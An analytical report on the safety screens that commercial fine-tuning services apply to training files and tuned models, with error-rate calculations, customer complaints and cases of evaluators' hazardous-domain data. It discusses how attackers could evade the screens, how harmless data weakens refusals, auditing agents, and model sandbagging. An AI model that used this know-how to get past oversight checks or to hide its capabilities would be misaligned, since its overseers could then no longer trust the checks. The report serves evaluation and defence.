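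OpenAI wrote that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning service since August 2023, so whatever checks it uses have had to work at that scale. Human reviewers could hardly read all those training files, and a false-positive rate of just 1% would wrongly block thousands of jobs.

### Which categories could catch hazardous-domain data

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft names biology, chemistry or cyber in its published list of harm categories for fine-tuning. Microsoft's list, which applies to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, has four entries. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the descriptions, because neither company explains how its categories apply to scientific or security data.

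| Service | Category | What it covers | Could it catch biology, chemistry or cyber data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting | Yes, if an answer reads like instructions for a crime |
| OpenAI | advice | Guidance that violates OpenAI's policies | Possibly |
| OpenAI | sensitive; highly-sensitive | Data that violates OpenAI's policies | Unclear, as OpenAI doesn't define the data |
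| OpenAI | violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Incidentally, for example in accounts of poisoning |
| OpenAI | self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it | Incidentally, for example in data on lethal doses |
| OpenAI | self-harm/intent | Statements that the speaker is harming themselves or means to | Unlikely |
| OpenAI | propaganda | Praise or assistance for an ideology that violates OpenAI's policies | Unlikely |
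| OpenAI | harassment/threatening; hate; hate/threatening | Threats and hateful content | Unlikely |
| OpenAI | sexual; sexual/minors | Sexual content, including any that involves minors | Unlikely |
| Azure | violence | Violent content | Incidentally |
| Azure | self-harm | Self-harm content | Incidentally |
| Azure | hate and fairness; sexual | Hateful or unfair content; sexual content | Unlikely |

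OpenAI's nearest category is "illicit." A file of working exploits for known software flaws would fit it well, because an exploit is an instruction for breaking into something, even if a security team wrote it to test its own systems. It is harder to predict how a classifier would treat multiple-choice questions about virology. A classifier that looks for harmful instructions might let the file through, because the answer "C" doesn't instruct anyone to do anything, but one that flags files by subject might block it.

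OpenAI lists these 13 categories for its test of the tuned model but does not publish a separate list for the training-data screen. The rejection message refers to OpenAI's usage policies as a whole, so the screen could cover content that is not in the table. Azure uses the same four categories for both checks. Based on those categories alone, Azure should accept most hazardous-domain data, unless the examples describe injury or death or the classifiers flag more than the category names suggest.

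### How Microsoft, Amazon and Google compare

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Azure as they stood in November 2025. Before training, the service scans the data for harmful content. If it finds any above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. After training, the service simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. Microsoft uses the same approach to test its base models. It doesn't charge for a job that fails either check.

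Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft lets some customers relax Azure's separate content filters for models in use, but an evaluator with that permission would still face the standard checks on training. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025; "RAI" stands for responsible AI) describes this happening to an organisation building a classifier. The error message was more useful than OpenAI's because it gave the number of flagged examples, 70 for violence, and pointed to line numbers.

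Microsoft also says that it doesn't store training data in connection with the evaluations and keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. An evaluator with hazardous data might welcome this, given the risk of leaks that Charnock and colleagues describe. But the verdict alone would be of little use to someone who wanted to contest it.

Amazon offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, through its Bedrock service. In *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an error that occurs when automated tests flag a job for material that may be inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS tells customers to remove anything that conflicts with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact Support if the problem continues. It doesn't list the harm categories or describe the tests. The error message mentions only the training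 material, so it is unclear whether Bedrock also tests the tuned model.

Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) adds that the company's fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. That sounds like protection built into the training procedure, such as the token-weighting method that Qi, Panda and colleagues tested, but Anthropic neither describes the technique nor reports a measurement of its effect. The same post illustrates a problem for any data screen, which is that a useful safety project can produce a training file that looks harmful. Anthropic fine-tuned Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums, raising its classification accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. The training file for such a task has to contain some insults, threats and explicit content so that the model can learn to recognise them.

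Google publishes the least about safety checks on tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers the process from dataset to finished model without mentioning a safety screen for either. The guide includes an optional evaluation after training, but the customer chooses the measures, and the guide's example is fluency. Google may still run safety checks that the guide doesn't mention. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google uses safety classifiers to look for suspicious activity when its models are in use, and may log a customer's prompts to investigate it. If that were the only safeguard, a customer could easily remove a model's refusals and would first attract attention when asking it harmful questions.

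### What the companies don't disclose

OpenAI and Microsoft don't disclose what their classifiers flag or how much flagged material they accept, so customers can't be sure in advance whether a file will pass. They use phrases such as "too many examples" and "acceptable rate" without giving numbers. They also don't publish the prompts they use to test tuned models, and they can change these tests without telling customers. One customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model had failed even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed.

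Providers have good reason to keep some of this secret. If OpenAI announced that it accepted files with up to 3% flagged examples, an attacker would upload a file with 2.9%. If it published its test prompts, a customer could train a model to refuse those and answer everything else. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why customers have no clear way to challenge a mistake. A company could review disputed files by hand, and ask who the customer is and what the model is for, without revealing its thresholds. This would help evaluators more than publishing the thresholds would, because an evaluator's file can look the same as a misuser's.

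The fine-tuning guides from OpenAI and Microsoft describe no way to appeal, only correcting the data and trying again. AWS directs customers to Support but doesn't say whether Support can overrule the tests. OpenAI may also have a less public route. In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a poster who appeared to work for OpenAI mentioned a "trust tier" in which the company reviews the use cases of its partners, large and small. Such an arrangement could in principle accommodate outside evaluators, but a forum post is weak evidence for it, and the thread was about images, not hazardous-domain data.

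### Which models customers can still tune

OpenAI doesn't offer its newest models for public fine-tuning, so an evaluator of those models never reaches the data-screening step. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning guide lists only GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, all from April 2025. The vision guide lists an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and reinforcement fine-tuning works only with o4-mini. No GPT-5 or GPT-6 model appears in these guides.

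The staged closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service ends on January 6, 2027, when the last customers lose the ability to start new jobs. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the result for about a week. OpenAI says that developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running, but they have to negotiate this.

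OpenAI has scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so outside researchers who want to repeat the 2023 experiments will have to use other models.

Tessl, a software company that covered the closure on its blog, reports that OpenAI explained it to developers by saying that its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning. This is plausible for ordinary customers, because a stronger model can often pick up a house style or an output format from instructions alone. It can often learn a test's format the same way, which is enough for some evaluators. But a stronger model doesn't help an evaluator when the model refuses to answer or underperforms on purpose.

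The closure also removes a route to misuse. If no customer can train GPT-6, evaluators have less reason to test what customers could train it to do. They would still have reason to test a fine-tuned version because the weights could be stolen or the model could be sandbagging, but they would need OpenAI to give them private access. OpenAI's notice covers "self-serve" fine-tuning, so it does not rule out such access.

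Anthropic's 2024 post lists only Claude 3 Haiku as available for fine-tuning. The service entered preview in July 2024 and became generally available that November. AWS's troubleshooting guide still listed the error message about Anthropic's terms in August 2026, but that doesn't establish that customers can still start a fine-tuning job. Even if they can, Haiku was Anthropic's fastest and cheapest model in mid-2024, and its best score on a biology test today would be weak evidence of how well the company's current models would do.

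Google is the main exception. In June 2026 the sample code in its tuning guide trained Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much newer model than any that OpenAI's guides offer. Google recommends turning a tuned model's thinking off or down to the minimum, because supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the answers in the file without the reasoning that would normally precede them. Reducing thinking may be harmless for sorting support tickets, but on a hard problem in biology or computer security, where a model may need to reason at length, it could lower the score and defeat the purpose of the training. An evaluator would do well to test the tuned model with thinking on and off, and to compare both results with the untuned model's.

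Companies also sell hosted fine-tuning for open-weight models, but screening the data would be less of an obstacle there, because an evaluator could download the weights and train on her own or rented hardware. At least one large provider, Databricks, now directs customers toward doing their own training. The *Tutorial* for its managed fine-tuning service carries a notice that the service has reached its end of life, and recommends a product that supplies the computing power.

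## Measured error rates of the checks

OpenAI and Microsoft don't give error rates for either check in their fine-tuning guides. But OpenAI has published accuracy figures for some of its other safety classifiers, and outside researchers have measured how well an automated auditor tells harmful fine-tuning jobs from ordinary ones. With a few assumptions, these figures roughly indicate how often a check would stop a legitimate customer.

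### Precision, recall and the area under the curve

Suppose a screen checks 1,000 training examples, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 120 examples, and 80 of those are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that are harmful, is 80/120, or 67%. Its recall, the share of harmful examples that it flags, is 80/100, or 80%. It also flags 40 of the 900 legitimate examples, which gives a false-positive rate of about 4.4%.

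Precision depends heavily on how common harmful examples are. If only 10 of the 1,000 examples were harmful and the screen had the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag 8 harmful examples and 44 legitimate ones, and its precision would drop to 15%.

Most classifiers give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful examples, so recall rises, but it usually lets in more legitimate ones too, so precision falls. Plotting precision $P$ against recall $R$ for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is

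$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 P(R)\, dR$$

The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of harmful examples in the test set, 0.1 in the first case above and 0.01 in the second. The area is useful for comparing classifiers on the same test, but a customer can't use it to work out how often a classifier is wrong at the threshold the provider has chosen.

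### OpenAI's figures for its other classifiers

The public moderation model is much better at recognising sexual content than instructions for crimes. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an area under the curve of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for "illicit" and 0.725 for "illicit/violent", which adds references to violence or to obtaining a weapon. The two illicit categories are the closest to hazardous-domain data.

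Part of the gap may come from the test set. Every narrower category in the document scores below the broader one it belongs to. For example, threatening harassment scores 0.637, while harassment scores 0.832. Narrower categories may be harder to recognise, but they are probably also rarer, and rarity alone lowers the area under the curve. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples of each category the test set contained.

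The document is from June 2026, but the tests date from the model's release in September 2024. They cover text only, and all the test data came from public sources.

The fine-tuning screen may also use a different model, or several. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that the service rejected a file in which the public model had flagged nothing, even at a threshold of 0.001. The published figures therefore show how hard it is to classify illicit content, but they do not measure the screen's error rates.

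OpenAI has also tested models that reason about a written policy before they label a text, which is probably closer to how the GPT-4-powered part of the 2023 screen worked. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares two such open-weight models, released as gpt-oss-safeguard, with an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. On OpenAI's own test, the larger open model was right 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%.

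These low scores come from a strict test. Each model judged a text under several policies at once, and OpenAI counted the answer as correct only if it matched the right label for every policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it combined. If there were ten, and the errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would score about 46.3%.

On two public datasets with a more ordinary test, the same models did better. OpenAI reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

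$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Safety Reasoner had an F1 score of 82.8% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and 81.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot. The open models were within about two points of it on both. If a classifier with an F1 score of 82% had equal precision and recall, almost a fifth of its flags would be wrong and it would miss almost a fifth of the harmful texts.

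These scores don't show how the models would handle virology questions or exploit code. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models without adding any biological or cybersecurity data, and it doesn't report accuracy by subject. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than these models, particularly on complex risks. A provider could train such a classifier for biology, but it would need many examples of both legitimate research and harmful requests.

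The poster who appeared to work for OpenAI in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* wished the company had "better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not". The thread was about images, but low precision is also the problem when a screen rejects legitimate customers' files of other kinds.

### How small errors add up over a training file

If a screen wrongly flags 1% of legitimate examples and rejects any file containing a flagged example, the chance that a legitimate file of $n$ examples passes is $0.99^n$. A 50-example file, the size OpenAI suggests starting with, would pass about 60% of the time, and a 500-example file only about 0.7% of the time.

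The 1% is a plausible assumption. A customer in the same thread on image fine-tuning counted about 100 wrongly rejected images out of 22,000, or 0.5%, though some of these may have been download failures. Another customer claimed almost 80%, but a later post attributed the problem to human faces in the images, which OpenAI's policy excludes, so many of those rejections were probably correct.

The zero-tolerance rule is harder to defend, given the "too many examples" wording of OpenAI's rejection message. Microsoft's Azure service allows up to 200 skipped examples for images, according to an error message posted by a customer, Hassan K (2025). OpenAI may be stricter about the worst material, since the apparent employee in the image thread mentioned examples that "block the file entirely".

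In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran HelpSteer, a public dataset for making models more helpful, through the public moderation model. It flagged 10.75% of the examples, including a reflection on what death is. They still trained GPT-4o on HelpSteer through OpenAI's service. If one flag from the public model were enough to reject a file, even a file of 50 random HelpSteer examples would pass only about 0.3% of the time.

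With a tolerated share of flags, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

where $q$ is the rate at which the screen wrongly flags examples and $m$ is the largest number of flags it accepts. The table compares zero tolerance with a made-up tolerance of 2%, which allows one flag in a 50-example file and ten in a 500-example file.

| Legitimate examples wrongly flagged | Size of file | Chance of passing, no flags allowed | Chance of passing, 2% allowed |
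|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 60% | 91% |
| 1% | 500 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 10% | 50 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 500 | almost zero | almost zero |

With a tolerance for flagged examples, an ordinary customer's file becomes less likely to be rejected as it grows, whereas without one it becomes more likely. The share of flagged examples in a large file is close to the screen's true error rate, so the outcome depends mainly on whether that rate is above or below the tolerance. For an evaluator whose subject matter is falsely flagged 10% of the time, a 2% tolerance makes almost no difference, and adding more examples makes rejection more likely.

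Both versions of the calculation assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely in a file of similar examples. In the extreme case, a 1% error rate could mean that the screen flags every example in 1% of legitimate files and none in the rest, so 99% of legitimate files would pass regardless of size. This would be much better for the average customer than independent errors, but an evaluator's file of virology questions could well be in the 1% that fail.

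### Why most flagged jobs could be legitimate

Egler and colleagues tried a more thorough check, an auditing agent that uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and tools for examining a fine-tuning job. Depending on the setup, the agent can read the training data, question the model from before and after training, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and write its own code. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

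The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tuned models, which they built from attacks in earlier research, and five benign ones. All 13 had come through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The researchers deliberately chose attacks that get past OpenAI's checks, so this doesn't show that the checks miss every attack. They ran more than 1,400 audits, 20 for each model with each set of tools.

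| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs detected with no false positives | With 1% false positives | With 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, both models and harmful requests adapted to the job | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
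| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor's best detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 56.2%. It did much worse when it had only the training data or only the tuned model's responses to standard requests. These two conditions are the closest equivalents of a commercial service's training-data screen and its check of the tuned model. Screens that judge examples one at a time can miss datasets that are harmful as a whole, and the public moderation model flagged nothing in most of the eight harmful datasets. Making such a screen stricter would therefore mostly produce more false positives.

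Suppose a provider used the best version of the auditor on all its jobs, and 1 job in 1,000 was malicious. By Bayes' theorem, the share of flagged jobs that were malicious would be

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.562}{0.001 \times 0.562 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.053$$

If 100 out of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would catch 56 of them and miss 44. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 legitimate jobs, so about 95% of the jobs it flagged would be legitimate.

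The share of flagged jobs that are malicious depends heavily on how common malicious jobs are overall, which is a guess here. If 1 job in 100 were malicious, about 36% of flagged jobs would be. If 1 in 10,000 were, about 0.6% would be. At the original guess of 1 in 1,000, the provider would need to cut false positives to about 1 in 1,800 legitimate jobs, while still catching as many malicious jobs, for half of its flags to be correct.

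The 1% false-positive rate is also uncertain. The 56.2% detection result comes from 260 audits, only 100 of which were of benign models, and one of those 100 was wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold enough to remove that error would cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. If the 100 audits were independent, one error would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 5%, at which only about 1% of flagged jobs would be malicious. But the audits were 20 repeats on each of five models, so the uncertainty is larger.

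With only the training data and the two models as tools, detection improved when another agent reviewed ten separate audits and then investigated for itself. This version caught 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false positives. But zero false positives in 100 audits could still mean a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

For evaluators, the benign jobs that the auditor found suspicious are more worrying than the averages. The auditor gave high risk scores to a dataset of questions about proteins and their role in disease, on the grounds that it supplied false medical information. Another dataset contained insecure code written for teaching, which the researchers concede could be harmful in some contexts. These were the only biology and security datasets among the five benign ones. The auditor's suspicion of some benign models did have some basis, because ordinary training had weakened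 their refusals.

Egler and colleagues used Sonnet as the auditor because the safeguards on Opus 4, another Anthropic model, made it refuse to engage with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content. A provider's automated auditor could likewise refuse to review the files that most need careful judgement.

An audit that used the training data and both models cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Audits with more tools cost more. In the example above, the provider would have about 1,055 flagged jobs to look at out of 100,000, which human reviewers could plausibly handle. Because many of the flags would be wrong, it makes more sense to use them to choose jobs for review than to block customers automatically.

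### How safety scores vary from run to run

A tuned-model check with a fixed pass threshold can also err by chance. Fraser and colleagues measured this with 150 saved copies of fine-tuned models. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. They saved a copy after each of five epochs and gave each copy the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

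In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Part of this spread came from the temperature setting of 0.7, which made the models pick each token partly at random. But scores also differed between seeds at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable token.

The Llama models were also more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero in every comparison, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. A provider that tests at one temperature could therefore approve a model that behaves worse at the temperature a customer uses. Scores also varied across repeated tests of a single model at 0.7, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

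Scores also varied widely among five versions of GPT-4o-mini that the team trained on Alpaca through OpenAI's service.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's answers to the same harmful request differ between runs. He gave 876 requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request 20 times (four temperatures with five seeds each). Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the majority label over all 20 runs 92.5% of the time.

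These models had no extra fine-tuning, and their instability varied widely by topic. On Llama, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. Two grading models agreed on only 89.1% of answers, so some of the apparent changes in behaviour were probably due to inconsistent grading.

Changes on individual requests can cancel out over a long test, but the remaining noise can still determine whether a model passes a threshold. Suppose a check uses 100 harmful questions in a category and blocks the model if it answers more than 5. A model that would answer 4% of such questions in the long run should pass, but would fail about 21% of the time. One that would answer 7% should fail, but would pass about 29% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same 5% threshold, the two error rates would drop to about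 5% and under 1%. OpenAI's real error rates could be higher or lower, depending on its thresholds and how many questions it uses.

Asking more questions would measure one trained model better, but it wouldn't remove the differences between models trained with different seeds. A customer could follow the same recipe twice and get one model that passes and one that fails. But the customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* got a different verdict with the same data and seed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests a fault in the check rather than chance.

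Noise in the test matters most for ordinary customers whose training has slightly weakened a model's refusals. For an evaluator whose model no longer refuses, a more precise test would only block that model more reliably.

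## Reports of rejected files, and the case of biology, chemistry and cyber data

Since 2024, customers of OpenAI and Microsoft have complained that safety checks stopped them from training models on political tweets, film dialogue and other data they considered harmless. Outside evaluators don't seem to have published any first-hand accounts of a provider refusing their biology, chemistry or cyber files. Whether the checks block such files can therefore only be inferred from the complaints, one research team's results and the kinds of harm the providers say they look for.

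### What customers report

In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic described trying to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. The training-data screen blocked the file, which contained some crude language, although the same task had run on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's support team suggested removing the problem examples and later encouraged another attempt. The academic then tried a public benchmark for detecting a tweet's stance, which the post identifies as SemEval 2018, but the screen blocked that too. The thread dates from after July 2024, when OpenAI opened GPT-4o mini to fine-tuning, and it had 41 replies by June 2025.

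Other customers in the thread tried cleaning their files with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in each category of harm. One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool flagged as harmful, but the screen still rejected the file. Another customer's data never scored above 0.12 in any category and was also rejected. A third, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, got a file accepted only after deleting everything that scored above 0.001 and then a few remaining lines about politics, which cut the file from 120 lines to 15. In October 2025, the customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* found that even that threshold did not guarantee acceptance. One customer found that the service accepted examples the public tool had flagged.

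The poster of *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, from August 2025, had also checked every example with the moderation API before uploading the file. The account is a little inconsistent, since the poster first claims that the API flagged none of the examples and later says it flagged "hardly anything". The poster may also have uploaded the original file instead of the cleaned one.

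On Microsoft's Azure service, the complaints are mostly about data refused for violence. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes an attempt to train GPT-4o on conversations that included scenes from films and television. Azure refused the data for violence, then refused it again after Cohen cleaned it with OpenAI's public moderation tool. His script defines a strict threshold of 0.001 but never uses it, so it removed only what the tool flagged at its normal setting. In February 2025, Azure refused Ayala's classifier data even though her organisation had permission to change the content filters. The flagged examples were in the validation file, which contains the data a customer sets aside for testing. Azure could therefore refuse test questions that an evaluator uploads, even if her training examples are fine.

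Customers have also complained about the tuned-model check. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* (probably autumn 2025), whose data passed once and later failed, was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into step-by-step plans for analysing it. Around May 2026, thomas11 wrote in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* that OpenAI had flagged a $500 job for harassment, although the data only taught the model a small programming language. He said the same thing had happened several times before on jobs costing about $5, and later added that OpenAI's support system had told him the failed job cost nothing.

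### How much the complaints prove

Forum posts don't show how often the checks go wrong, because customers whose files pass have no reason to post. A few dozen complaints among hundreds of thousands of trained models could mean a very low error rate, or a high one if most customers give up without posting. Nobody outside the companies has checked the rejected files, and customers might not notice or mention the examples that caused the rejection.

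Some of the failures were also faults that OpenAI could fix. When the tuned-model check crashed in February 2026, four more customers replied in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* that they had the same problem. Two of them had tried several completely different datasets. The customer whose dataset passed and then failed was advised, in the reply about an update, to wait a day or two and try again.

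The reports that make comparisons with GPT-3.5 are the most informative. In the October 2025 case, the service accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but refused it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. If the poster is right that the file was identical, OpenAI must have screened it differently for the newer models. Two customers in the longer thread also had no trouble with GPT-3.5. One was the political researcher. The other was training on "moderation examples", presumably to recognise harmful content, and found this practically impossible on the newer model.

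### A research team that lost its tuned models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) describe the best-documented rejections in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. To learn how a small share of bad training data changes a model, they fine-tuned several GPT models through OpenAI's service. Each file had 5,000 examples, of which between 0% and 2% were harmful, politically biased or insecure. The harmful version mixed passages from books with up to 100 full answers to harmful requests.

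GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each went through four fine-tuning runs on files of this kind. The training-data screen accepted the file every time, but after training, OpenAI's tuned-model check disabled all eight models.

| Training data | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages only (two runs per model) | One passed, one blocked | Both blocked |
| Book passages with 0.5% to 2% harmful answers (four runs) | All blocked | All blocked |
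| Book passages with 0.5% to 2% hostile commentary on Joe Biden (four runs) | All passed | All blocked |
| Web code, with 0% to 2% of examples containing a security flaw (five runs) | All passed | All passed |

The check on the finished model stopped 14 of the 15 blocked runs. The training-data screen stopped the other, the GPT-4o mini run with the largest share of political commentary. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI tolerates a small share of harmful examples because a stricter threshold would produce many false positives.

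This is consistent with the forum complaints, in which the screen seems far too strict, if the screen judges a file by the share of examples it flags. Bowen and colleagues hid a few bad examples among thousands of ordinary ones, while the political researcher's file was entirely political. An evaluator's file would be more like the political researcher's.

Bowen and colleagues could not measure how harmful the training had made the models that OpenAI disabled, so their chart lacks those results. This is the closest published case to an evaluator losing a measurement because of the checks. It still differs from a biology test, because the team deliberately included answers to harmful requests in the training data, and the check is meant to block models trained on such answers.

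### Why the blocking of evaluators is an inference

Evaluators haven't described rejected biology, chemistry or cyber files, possibly because agreements restrict what they publish, or because they expect a refusal and use an open-weight model from the start. It may also be that few have submitted such files, or that the files usually pass.

Some evidence supports that last possibility. The benign datasets that Egler and colleagues put through OpenAI's service included questions about proteins and disease, and insecure code written for teaching. Bowen and colleagues' ten runs on web code also passed both checks. So OpenAI doesn't reject everything to do with biology or security. But these were mild examples. Bowen and colleagues' flawed code left out a protection on a web page, which is much milder than code written to break into one, and it appeared in at most 100 of the 5,000 examples.

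There are three reasons to expect rejections. The screen has apparently rejected much milder material than an evaluator would use. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers instructions for illegal acts, and many hazardous examples resemble such instructions. The tuned-model check also seems to test whether the model still refuses, while an evaluator may be training it to stop refusing.

OpenAI has a classifier for risky biology and chemistry elsewhere in its service. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if it continues, usually after seven days. OpenAI offers a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences.

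The document doesn't mention applying this classifier to training files, and the models that OpenAI's customers can fine-tune are older than GPT-5. But a company that already has such a classifier could easily run it on training data, so the absence of biology from the published fine-tuning categories is only mildly reassuring.

### Three datasets, check by check

Suppose an evaluator has three files of 300 examples each. The first contains questions about failed virology experiments, with explanations of how to fix them. The second contains solutions to capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable computer to find hidden text. The third contains procedures for chemical reactions. All three descriptions sound like ordinary course material.

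A researcher would need to be an existing customer. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers, and Microsoft gave new customers until March 31, 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini on Azure.

| Dataset | OpenAI's training-data screen | Azure's training-data screen | Tuned-model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Could go either way | Probably passes | Depends on how often the original model refused |
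| Capture-the-flag solutions | More likely to fail than pass | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Chemistry procedures | Depends on the substances | Probably passes | The most likely of the three to fail |

Nobody seems to have published a test of these files on either service, so the entries are educated guesses. Those in the Azure column are the most likely to be right, because Azure checks for violence, self-harm, hate and sexual content, and none of the files needs to contain any. Its classifier could still misread technical language. Security writing often uses words like "attack" and "kill", and if OpenAI's check can flag training data for a programming language as harassment, Azure's might flag an exploit as violence.

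An answer to a virology troubleshooting question might tell a student to check the age of the cells or the temperature of the incubator, as a laboratory manual would. A classifier that looks for criminal instructions would probably accept this answer, but one that responds to the subject, as OpenAI's screen seems to do with politics, could reject the entire file. The outcome is hard to predict without knowing which kind of classifier OpenAI uses.

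**Capture-the-flag exercises.** Solutions to these exercises contain working commands for getting into a system, often with very little text explaining that the system is part of a game. Out of context, an example could look exactly like help with a real intrusion, so there is a serious risk that the file would be flagged as "illicit". The accepted runs on insecure code are weak evidence that it would pass. If it did, the tuned model would have a fair chance of passing too, because models often help with openly labelled exercises already, and training on the answers would then remove few refusals.

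The screen should accept a procedure for making aspirin and reject one for making a nerve agent. An evaluator's chemistry file would probably fall between the two, covering substances chosen because making them takes similar skills to a dangerous synthesis. Recipes for illegal drugs have the same form as recipes for legal compounds, so the classifier would have to recognise the product or the ingredients to tell them apart.

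The chemistry file could pass the screen on its content and still produce a model that fails because of the file's format. Fraser and colleagues cite He and others (2024), who found that the harmless training examples that most weaken a model's refusals tend to contain lists, bullet points or mathematics. Chemistry procedures have a similar format, since they are numbered lists full of quantities.

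### When the data pass but the model fails

In Bowen and colleagues' four runs on plain book passages, the screen accepted the file every time, but the tuned-model check then blocked three of the four models. The task itself may explain this. Each example gave the model part of a passage and trained it to continue, so the data contained thousands of examples of continuing the given text and none of declining. The books also included some menacing content, such as the paper's sample passage, in which a monster reaches for a pistol.

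An evaluator can roughly gauge the risk beforehand by asking the original model her training questions. If it answers nearly all of them, training on full answers should change its refusals little, apart from any effect of the format. If it refuses most of them, the training has to change how the model begins its replies, and that change may spread to the subjects the provider tests. The check is therefore most likely to block a model when refusals had kept the evaluator from seeing most of what it can do, which is also when she would learn the most from training it.

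A model that has stopped refusing altogether will probably fail OpenAI's check, since the check is named "refusals_v3" and every GPT-4o model that Bowen and colleagues trained on harmful answers failed it. The outcome is much less clear for a model that answers virology questions freely but still refuses requests about hate or violence. It might pass on Azure, where the test conversations cover only the four general categories. OpenAI's check, however, has an "illicit" category that could include questions close to the evaluator's subject. That check also passed GPT-4o versions with a nearly maximal political bias, so it does not catch every change.

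If the service blocks a model, the evaluator gets no score for it. She can't conclude that the model is safe, and she can't conclude that it is dangerous, because losing its refusals is little evidence of how much it knows about virology. If she reports only the score from before training, a reader could easily mistake it for the best the model can do.

### Can the contents of a file reveal intent?

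Because a misuser's training file can match an evaluator's line for line, a screen that sees only the file must give both the same answer, however accurate it is. Bayes' theorem makes the point more exactly. For a file $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{misuser} \mid x)}{P(\text{evaluator} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{misuser})}{P(x \mid \text{evaluator})} \times \frac{P(\text{misuser})}{P(\text{evaluator})}$$

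The last fraction is the odds before anyone reads the file. If misusers and evaluators are equally likely to write $x$, the middle fraction is 1, so reading the file leaves the odds unchanged. The file only distinguishes these two groups from other customers, such as a shop with a folder of support tickets.

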